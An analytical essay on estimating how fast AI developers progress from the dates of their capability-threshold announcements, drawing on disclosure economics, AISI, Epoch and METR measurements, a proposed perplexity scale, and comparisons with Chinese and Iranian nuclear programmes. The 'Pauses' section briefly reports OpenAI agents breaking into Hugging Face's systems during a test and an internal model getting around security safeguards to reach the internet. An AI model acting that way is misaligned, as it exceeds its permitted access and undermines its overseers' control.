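Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One reason is that investors are often unsure whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who knows nothing. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that managers disclose some of what they know and hide the rest.

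Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and investors think there is a 90% chance that the manager knows it. The manager discloses any value above some cut-off and hides any value below it. If the manager is silent, investors set the price at the company's average value, given that the manager either knows nothing, in which case the average is 50, or is hiding a value below the cut-off. In equilibrium this price equals the cut-off, about 24, because a manager with exactly that value does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent.

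About a third of managers therefore say nothing, and two-thirds of those know the value and are withholding it. If investors thought the manager had a 50% chance of knowing the value, the cut-off would rise to 41, and at 99% it would fall to 9. Unravelling occurs in the limit where investors are certain the manager knows.

A developer that would rather not admit crossing a threshold can also stay silent and be mistaken for one that is still testing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

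Outsiders can reduce this cover by learning whether the tests are finished, even without learning the results. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that a company's disclosure cut-off falls as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. Outside news can also expose concealment. Jung and Kwon note that if investors learn bad news independently and the manager responds with information showing that things are less bad than they feared, his response reveals that he had been withholding that information.

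### A value that keeps changing

In these models the hidden fact stays the same, but a developer's capability level changes between announcements. *Disclosing a Random Walk* (Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz, 2024) describes a company whose value changes every period by a random amount that averages zero. In each period the manager has a fixed chance of learning the current value. He can then disclose it, with proof, or stay silent, but he can't disclose it later. Investors set the share price at the value they expect, and the manager wants to maximise a weighted sum of the prices over all periods.

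The manager again uses a cut-off, which depends on what he has disclosed before. (Kremer and colleagues call it a threshold, but it is a company value, not a level of AI capability.) In a one-period model he would disclose only values that raise the price. Here, in every period but the last, the cut-off is below the price investors would set if he stayed silent, so he sometimes discloses news that lowers the price.

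He does this because silence lowers the price more when investors are less certain of the value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manager knows the value, and investors' beliefs about it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. In the one-period model, silence cuts the price to about 9 below the average value. With a standard deviation of 20, it cuts the price to about 18 below, because the manager could be withholding much worse news.

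A manager whose value exactly equals the silence price gets the same price today whether he speaks or not. If he speaks, investors will start the next period uncertain only about the latest change, whereas if he stays silent they will also be uncertain about all the earlier changes and will treat a second silence more harshly. He therefore strictly prefers to speak, and so does a manager with a slightly lower value. The less weight he gives to the current price, the more bad news he is willing to disclose, at least in the two-period case.

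The share price also falls with each period of silence, much as estimates of a developer's speed do under the prompt rule. Here, part of the decline comes from suspicion, since investors know that a manager with good news would probably have spoken.

Aghamolla and An (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News*, reach a similar result even when investors are sure the manager knows the company's value. In their two-period model, she has to pay to disclose it. She sometimes discloses even when silence would bring a higher price today, because investors will then be less suspicious if she stays silent in the next period. A manager who has just disclosed is also less likely to disclose in the next period, so a short silence after an announcement is weak evidence of bad news.

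### From share prices to capability thresholds

The effect of accumulated doubt is the part of these models that applies most directly here. After a long silence, a developer that wants investors to think it is progressing quickly has a reason to publish even a disappointing result, because investors may otherwise imagine something worse. But a developer at 38 points has no threshold crossing to announce, so it would have to release a score or explain that it had fallen short.

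Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the rule that a manager must disclose information at once or not at all. If managers could release old information later, they might hold back anything that would lower today's price. The rule doesn't fit AI developers. A developer that crossed a threshold in March can still prove in September that its system is past it, because its best system does not get worse. A developer can therefore always wait, and how waiting affects announcement dates is a separate problem.

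The models also treat the pace of change as known. Once a manager discloses the company's value, investors base their estimates on that figure, and his earlier silence stops mattering. Observers of an AI developer, by contrast, are trying to learn how fast it is progressing, so a long silence remains evidence even after an impressive announcement.

The largest difference is that the managers in these models all want investors to think the company's value is high, while an AI developer may want to look fast to investors and slow to rivals or regulators. Crossing a threshold can then be good news for one audience and bad news for another.

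Marinovic and Varas (2016) show in *No news is good news* that silence is bad news when observers expect a company to disclose good news, and good news when they expect it to disclose bad news. In their model, a company that hides bad news risks an expensive lawsuit if the news comes out later. They cite the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. The threat of a lawsuit makes silence more believable, so the company has less need to spend money publicising its good news. The same logic suggests that if an AI developer wants to look slow, its silence is evidence that it has not crossed a threshold only if it would face a heavy penalty for hiding it.

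Suspicion alone will not force such a developer to speak. Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that it has crossed a threshold, and a 90% chance that it knows whether it has. If it could prove that it had not crossed, it would do so whenever it knew this, and silence would raise the probability of a crossing to 91%. But test results are only a lower bound on ability, as OpenAI accepts in its framework, so a failed test cannot prove that an ability is absent. The developer therefore stays silent whether or not it has crossed, and the probability remains at 50%.

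## How far the dates of frontier AI announcements measure progress

The examples so far have used invented dates. Real dates are scarce because companies have announced few threshold crossings, and in most of their statements they stop short of claiming that one has happened. The table gives four statements by OpenAI and, for comparison, one early statement each from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

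| Date | Developer and model | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out a crossing in chemical and biological weapons |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached an early-warning level for chemical and biological weapons |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
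| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |

Only the last date marks a developer's outright statement that its model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without firm evidence that either model had reached that level. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4, and Google sets its early-warning level to trigger before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI placed the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra at Critical in October 2026, but this added no new crossing date because Astra had already crossed that threshold.

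The two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, give one interval. It lasts 183 days (6.0 months) if the 7 August statement counts as the Critical crossing, and 208 days (6.8 months) if the 1 September statement does. An observer who knew the distance between the thresholds would calculate a speed about 14% higher from the shorter interval than from the longer one.

OpenAI's dates for High in biology and High in cybersecurity are 203 days apart, and its date for Critical in cybersecurity is 208 days after that. The two intervals are similar by coincidence and are not evidence of steady progress. The first interval is between thresholds in two fields with separate tests, and a model can improve in one field without improving as much in the other.

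### What the two cybersecurity dates record

The 183-day interval has the advantage of comparing two statements of the same kind. In February OpenAI acted as though a model might be High, and in August as though a model might be Critical. The 208-day interval starts with a precaution and ends with a conclusion, and OpenAI took 25 days to get from one to the other with Astra. It gave no separate date for confirming High, although by August it was describing earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at that level. If confirming High had also taken 25 days, the two confirmations would again be 183 days apart.

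A precautionary date can be too early or too late. GPT-5.3-Codex may have fallen short of High, in which case OpenAI crossed the threshold later, with a better model. Or an internal model may have crossed it well before February.

The second possibility deserves some weight. OpenAI's rules give it little reason to announce a High model before launch day, and the February statement came with a launch, whereas the 7 August statement concerned a model still in development. The lag between crossing the threshold and announcing it was therefore probably longer in February than in August. The true interval between two crossings equals the announced interval plus the first lag minus the second, so a shrinking lag makes a developer look faster than it is.

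Outsiders have some evidence of how long a model can wait before release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in court that the committee had used its power to delay releases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, cites a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A lag of two to four months is large compared with a six-month interval between announcements.

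Release dates can also miss a capability threshold that a model crosses between versions. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had not released a new model between them. The later version completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had finished before.

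The frequency of releases also affects the interval between announcements. Suppose that a developer's internal systems improve steadily and that it announces threshold crossings only at launches. The average delay between a crossing and its announcement is three months if the developer launches every six months, and one month if it launches every two. If it switches from the first schedule to the second between two crossings, it will announce them about two months closer together than they occurred, even though its research has not sped up.

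### Pauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026, and the slowdowns affect any estimate of the speed of progress based on announcement dates. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and restored this work one workload at a time. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

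A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet, Business Standard reported. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

A pause in training slows the developer's progress, so its models cross thresholds later. A pause in evaluation lengthens the lag between a crossing and its announcement, because a model may already be past a threshold while nobody is testing it. The September pause covered both activities, so a late announcement after it does not show whether OpenAI crossed the threshold late or found out late.

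Whether to correct for a pause depends on what the observer wants to know. A regulator forecasting the next crossing should leave pauses in, since there may be more of them, while a rival estimating how fast OpenAI could move without pausing would take them out. If the whole two-week summer pause fell between 5 February and 7 August, and no progress happened during it, the 183 days contain 169 days of work, and the working speed was 8% higher than the speed calculated from the dates. The right correction is probably smaller, since OpenAI continued other research throughout.

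The figures below show how much the High-to-Critical interval depends on such assumptions. The 60 and 30 days are illustrative, chosen to match the two ways the February date could be wrong.

| When OpenAI crossed High | Days to 7 August | Days to 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the announcement | 183 | 208 |
| 60 days before it | 243 | 268 |
| 30 days after it | 153 | 178 |

Excluding two weeks of paused training from every figure would reduce the shortest to 139 days. The longest is 268 days. An observer could therefore defend two speeds that differ by a factor of 1.9 for the same distance between the thresholds.

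Anthropic's slowdown will affect the dates of its future announcements. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). The delay will grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic would otherwise have taken eight months to reach its next threshold, a six-week delay would make its progress look 15% slower. The effect could be smaller, since the company can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

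Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. *The Indian Express* reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, one to two months apart. At that pace, the newest model would be unavailable for capabilities research between a quarter and a half of the time. Research would slow by much less than that, because researchers could still use the previous model.

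Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. Tech Trenches nevertheless accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Observers can therefore be fairly confident that the pause happened, but they learned its approximate length from a list of risk factors and heard of the waiting period only five weeks later. A pause that a developer never disclosed would look to outsiders like slower progress.

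### The missing distance

Even perfect crossing dates would not supply the distance between High and Critical, to which OpenAI attaches no number. The nearest thing to an outside ruler comes from AISI, which publishes direct measurements of cybersecurity skill in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's success rates to calculate its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

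In November 2025 AISI estimated that doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends, and AISI does not yet know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-off jump.

These rates allow a rough guess at the distance between High and Critical. If OpenAI's horizon had doubled every 8 months, it would have grown 1.7-fold in 183 days and 1.8-fold in 208 days. If it had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown 2.4-fold and 2.7-fold over the same periods. The faster models since February suggest the real gain may have been even larger.

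The guess does not help estimate OpenAI's speed, however, because it uses AISI's figure for the speed of progress. It also assumes that task length is the right measure. To be Critical, a model must be able to attack hardened systems without human help, but AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended. AISI says that its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

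Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, so crossings announced under the old and new versions may not be comparable. In August, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to reflect more capable models, so any cybersecurity threshold it adds may use different definitions from those it used for Astra.

OpenAI follows two sets of rules at once. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act in mind, depends on specific thresholds for computing power, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not use. The two may also define catastrophic risk differently. An observer has to check which document a statement refers to before comparing it with an earlier statement.

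### Direct measures of speed

For models that outsiders can test, AISI's method is a better guide to the speed of progress than OpenAI's announcements. The announcement dates give only one interval, whereas AISI's scores cover enough models to show the estimated doubling time falling by almost half. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

AISI's measure has a ceiling, though. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

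In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI studied four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to past results, ranging from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity on a specific date, and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting.

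Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit all three best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch cautions that the three positive results come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer and developers have concentrated their training.

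Epoch faced the same problem with releases that affects threshold announcements. If it had carried each record score forward until the next one, more frequent releases would have looked like faster progress even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. Epoch instead drew a line between successive records and still found an acceleration. People who have only threshold dates can't make this correction because they have no scores to connect.

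### Models that outsiders cannot test

Threshold dates can add information to public scores like these because the scores mostly describe models that companies have released, whereas an announcement can concern a model that nobody outside the company has used. On 7 August, OpenAI told rivals and regulators that it had a model that might be Critical, while the models they could test were at High.

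Evidence from inside Anthropic shows how much unreleased models can matter. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

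Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The difference looks small compared with the uncertainty in either number, but Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it changes the interpretation. With public models alone, an observer could claim that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that claim hard to defend.

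METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Readers also have to take much of the reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic did let METR publish the estimate of speed itself, which no one could have worked out from Anthropic's announcement dates.

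The same episode shows a limit to what announcements can reveal about hidden models. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

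Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, comparing the assessment with Anthropic's safety policy and judging that the company seemed already to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. If she is right, when Anthropic announces this, if it ever does, will depend heavily on how it rounds an uncertain estimate. An error of a few per cent could move the announcement by months.

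The rules also determine which undisclosed models an announcement can reveal. OpenAI's Critical dates can refer to systems months from release, but its High dates generally can't. The reply therefore works for August 2026 but hardly at all for February.

Threshold labels may become more important as models reach the limits of existing tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's evaluations of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Thresholds defined in words can still be applied in that situation, as they were for Astra, but outsiders have less evidence for checking the date.

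### Proposals for a common scale

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a remedy for part of the spacing problem. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which A News dates to 22 November. He wants developers to measure models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen in training. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity:

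L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability given to the i-th one. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power L. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further major abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but can't predict what they will be. His chart shows a steep acceleration in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and in small part to automation.

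He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on the company's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, with the first test based on whether people can monitor the model. They complained that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause.

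Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, called for legislation that would limit how fast AI systems improve their successors and block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Neither company has set a threshold that others accept.

Agreed thresholds on a numerical scale would make announcement dates much more informative. Suppose developers all set thresholds at 0.76, 0.73 and 0.70, and one of them took six months to get from the first to the second and four months to get from the second to the third. Observers could calculate speeds of 0.005 and 0.0075 a month, a 50% increase. With High and Critical, they can't tell whether a shorter gap between announcements means faster progress or just a smaller step. Numerical thresholds would also let them compare developers directly, and luck and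 lag would be the main errors left. Lag might shrink too, because a developer can compute perplexity automatically during pretraining and would know of a crossing almost at once.

However, equal steps in perplexity may not be equal steps in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach this floor. If the floor were, hypothetically, 0.60, the step from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove 19% of the avoidable error and the step from 0.73 to 0.70 would remove 23%. Measured this way, the developer in the example would have accelerated by more than half.

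Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. This is a serious gap for measuring speed, since reasoning models account for most of the acceleration that Epoch found. A developer that concentrated on reasoning could advance quickly between two perplexity thresholds while appearing to make no progress.

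Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, and OpenAI's internal code is not available to its rivals. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, while Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove a model accurate. Pachocki thinks developers could find transferable ways to compare their models if they agreed to be open, but he did not name a first limit or a date. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

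A common limit would also change what a crossing date measures. If developers may not pass a threshold until their safeguards are ready, they cross only once both the capability and the safeguards are in place. Suppose a developer could pass a limit in month 6 but finishes the required monitoring in month 10. It crosses in month 10, and because its capabilities research has continued in the meantime, it may be ready for the next threshold soon afterwards. Observers would see a long interval followed by a short one, although the research had moved at a constant rate. They could correct for this only if the rules also required developers to publish when they first had the capability to cross, or when their safeguards passed.

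## How well intervals forecast nuclear programmes

Companies have announced too few AI thresholds for anyone to check whether forecasts based on their dates come true. Nuclear weapons programmes are a better test, because rival governments spent decades judging each other's speed from a few coarse milestones, and historians now know what happened. The two main milestones are the fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium atoms, and the far more powerful thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb, which uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse.

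### Five countries, the same two tests

Each interval below ends with a country's first test of a two-stage bomb with a yield of at least a megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT). In a two-stage bomb, a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate fusion stage. The last column gives another test that a historian might reasonably choose instead.

| Country | First fission test | First full thermonuclear test | Interval in months | Alternative end point |
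|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 87.5 | 1 March 1954, first with solid fusion fuel (103.5) |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 74.8 | 12 August 1953, single-stage "layer cake" (47.5) |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 61.2 | 15 May 1957, two-stage but under a megaton (55.4) |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 32.0 | 28 December 1966, two-stage at reduced yield (26.4) |
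| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102.4 | None |

The date a country crossed a nuclear threshold can be disputed even after a test explosion. Zhang (2024) explains in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that many Chinese nuclear experts count the device tested in December 1966, which had the principle, materials and configuration of a hydrogen bomb, as the country's first. Its designers had limited the yield to 122 kilotons to reduce fallout. But the Chinese ministry in charge had defined a hydrogen bomb as one that yields more than a megaton and gets over 30% of its energy from fusion, and only the 3.3-megaton bomb of June 1967 was large enough.

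The five intervals average 72 months with a standard deviation of 27, and the longest is more than three times the shortest. In October 1964, just after China's first test, an observer had only the American, Soviet and British intervals. Their average pointed to a Chinese hydrogen bomb at the end of 1970. The intervals were also shrinking by about 13 months each time, a trend that pointed to October 1968. China's hydrogen bomb came in June 1967, 16 months before the earlier date.

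If the three intervals had been random draws from one bell curve, the chance of an interval as short as China's would have been about 5%. An observer relying on the same three intervals would have made the opposite error about France, expecting its hydrogen bomb too early. When China tested its first fission device, 56 months had passed since France's first fission test, and France took another 46 months to test a hydrogen bomb.

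### What American analysts expected of China

Before China's first nuclear test, the CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) judged that China was unlikely to develop a thermonuclear weapon on its own during the 1960s. *The Communist Chinese Threat* (Keesing, 1963), a study for the Pentagon, considered the prevailing estimate of about 1970 too late. It reported that most experts believed China could develop a thermonuclear weapon within five or six years of its first fission test, which made 1969 feasible. That interval is close to the British and Soviet ones, although Keesing presented it as expert opinion and did not derive it from them.

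Keesing used other countries' experience to forecast China's first fission test. He estimated when a Chinese plant had begun to produce uranium metal, then added the time needed to make plutonium and build a device, assuming difficulties like those the French had faced. This gave a range from April 1963 to July 1964. China tested in October 1964, only three months after the end of that range.

He predicted the date correctly but was wrong about the material. For years, analysts had expected a plutonium device, and *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr, 2000) describes how startled they were when fallout showed that China had used uranium. Keesing had discussed a long building at Lanzhou that looked like part of a uranium enrichment plant. It had no power lines in early 1962, so he thought China might have abandoned or suspended the work. Three years later, the CIA named Lanzhou as the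 most likely source of the uranium.

After the test, analysts became vaguer. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) judged a deliverable thermonuclear weapon unlikely "for several years" and warned of serious gaps in the analysts' information. China dropped one from a bomber two years and four months later. Because "several years" has no clear limit, nobody can say exactly how wrong the forecast was.

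China's own leaders also expected the hydrogen bomb to take longer than it did. In November 1964 Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the programme, told Premier Zhou Enlai that it would probably take three to five years. Zhou said five years was too long, and in February 1965 the ministry set a target of 1968. Liu had far better information than the CIA, but the bomb came five months before even the earliest date in his range.

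American observers had some warning. Two of China's 1966 tests were its first attempts at thermonuclear weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1966 CINCPAC China Assessment*, which summarises the US Pacific Command's views. After the December test, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that China was using thermonuclear material. Officials could therefore tell reporters in June 1967 that China's claimed hydrogen bomb was "no surprise if true", according to UPI's *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967).

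Finney (1967), in *Peking Test Blast a Surprise to U.S.*, reported that officials were somewhat surprised because China's test came sooner than US intelligence had generally expected. They presumed that China did not yet have a deliverable weapon, and they did not know whether it had exploded the device on a tower or under a balloon, when in fact a bomber had dropped it.

### Why the second step was shorter for China

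China began work on the hydrogen bomb almost four years before its first fission test, so the interval between its fission and hydrogen bomb tests leaves out those years of research. It set up a theoretical group in December 1960, which grew to nearly 40 people. Some of the fission bomb's designers moved on to the hydrogen bomb after finishing their preliminary theoretical design in March 1963, 19 months before the fission test.

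The American interval has the opposite problem because it includes more than four years before President Truman ordered an all-out effort in January 1950. The 1952 test came 33 months after that order, almost the same as China's 32 months between tests. But China took 78 months if counted from the creation of its theoretical group.

A delay in the first step can also make the next one look fast, because work on later stages continues in the meantime. Keesing pointed out that if China's first test was delayed by something other than faulty plant design, its stockpile would probably grow faster afterwards and its second test would follow sooner. Limits that AI developers must not pass until their safeguards are ready would have the same effect, as the previous section showed.

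Late starters can also learn from others. Keesing expected the Chinese to benefit from knowing the published shapes and approximate weights of American warheads. Zhang describes almost exactly this. A deputy director of the theoretical division brought his colleagues magazines with photographs of nuclear missiles. The missiles were long cylinders, but the Soviet "layer-cake" design the Chinese had been studying was a sphere, so he concluded that a hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle.

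The team searched American and Soviet newspapers back to 1945 and found only one relevant sentence, about a "brilliant idea" of the physicist Edward Teller. From the photographs and that sentence, they learned that a solution existed and roughly what it looked like from outside, but they still had to find it.

Someone tracking the programme's level every day would have seen little movement for months and then a large jump when the discovery came. In the first half of 1965, the researchers rejected one design after another. That autumn, more than 50 of them went to Shanghai to run calculations on a computer. A programmer mistakenly entered 20 times too much fusion fuel and got a yield of three megatons. The error suggested that the fuel had to be much denser, and the physicist Yu Min worked out how to compress it with energy from a fission explosion. His first successful calculations came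 in early November.

China was also trying to shorten the interval. Liu Jie explained that the 1968 target would make China the fastest nuclear state to go from a first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. In January 1967 a senior scientist guessed that France would test a hydrogen bomb that year, and the team moved China's test from 1 October to 1 July. "Being ahead of France" became a slogan. Because China was trying to beat the earlier countries' intervals, those intervals were no longer a neutral guide to how long the work would take.

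Comparisons between AI developers that use the same thresholds need the same caution. A company that reaches one threshold a year after its rival may take less time than the rival did to reach the next, because it already knows that the step is possible, has read about the rival's methods, or has been working on both steps at once. It has moved faster between the thresholds, but it will not necessarily be faster beyond them, where no one has gone ahead of it.

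### From bombs to missiles

By 1967 American analysts had begun to overestimate how quickly China would develop missiles. That March, Denney (1967), of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported an estimate that China could begin flight tests of an intercontinental missile in 1967 and have a few usable ones in 1971. He said the assessment reflected the "rapid pace" of China's advanced weapons programme. Burr notes that China did not have an operational intercontinental missile until 1981.

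Analysts had used the speed of one kind of work to forecast another. Keesing wrote in 1963 that making a fission bomb was largely an industrial problem, whereas the step to a thermonuclear weapon depended mainly on scientific imagination. China had excellent physicists and could concentrate them on one question, but it lacked the many skilled workers and advanced factories that long-range missiles required. By September 1968 the CIA (1968) had judged that China had not made up for these shortages by following other countries' pioneering work and buying equipment and data from Japan and the West. The Cultural Revolution, a campaign of political upheaval that began in 1966, slowed missile development further.

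Forecasts were also less accurate when observers could not see the milestone. Nuclear tests were hard to hide because American sensors around the world could detect their sound waves, vibrations and fallout. The sensors helped to identify a test in December 1967 that China did not announce and that the State Department thought might have failed. But American intelligence did not notice when China began deploying its medium-range Dong Feng-2 missile in autumn 1966. In May 1968 State Department analysts, unaware that deployment had begun, tried to explain why it was late.

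Zhan (2007) concludes in *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon* that American intelligence outlined China's nuclear programme correctly on the whole but underestimated its thermonuclear ability.

### Turning Iran's stockpile into a speed

Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme had much better data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported every quarter how much enriched uranium Iran held. The useful information was in these amounts, since the reports came out on a regular schedule and their dates showed nothing about Iran's progress.

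Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a fission chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021. Outside analysts calculated its speed by dividing the change in the stockpile by the time between two measurements, as here for the last year before the war of June 2025:

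| Date | Stock enriched to 60% (kg) | Days since last figure | Gain (kg) | Gain per month (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2024 | 164.7 | – | – | – |
| 26 October 2024 | 182.3 | 70 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 | 105 | 92.5 | 26.8 |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 | 98 | 133.8 | 41.5 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 27 | 32.3 | 36.4 |

The IAEA estimates that about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if a country enriches it further. By May 2025, Iran was adding almost that much to its stockpile each month.

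A forecast using the October rate of 7.6 kg a month would have put the February stock at 209 kg, 66 kg too low, because in December 2024 Iran had started feeding uranium already enriched to 20% into centrifuges at its Fordow plant, which greatly increased output. The IAEA inspectors' reports were more useful than the quarterly figures in this case, because they disclosed the change within days. A forecast for 13 June using the May rate gives 445 kg, within about 1% of the IAEA's figure, because the plants were operating much as before.

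Changes in the stockpile can also be a misleading measure of production. Between late October 2023 and February 2024, Iran produced about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, but its stock fell from 128.3 to 121.5 kg, about 2 kg a month, because it diluted about 32 kg.

### How far Iran was from a bomb

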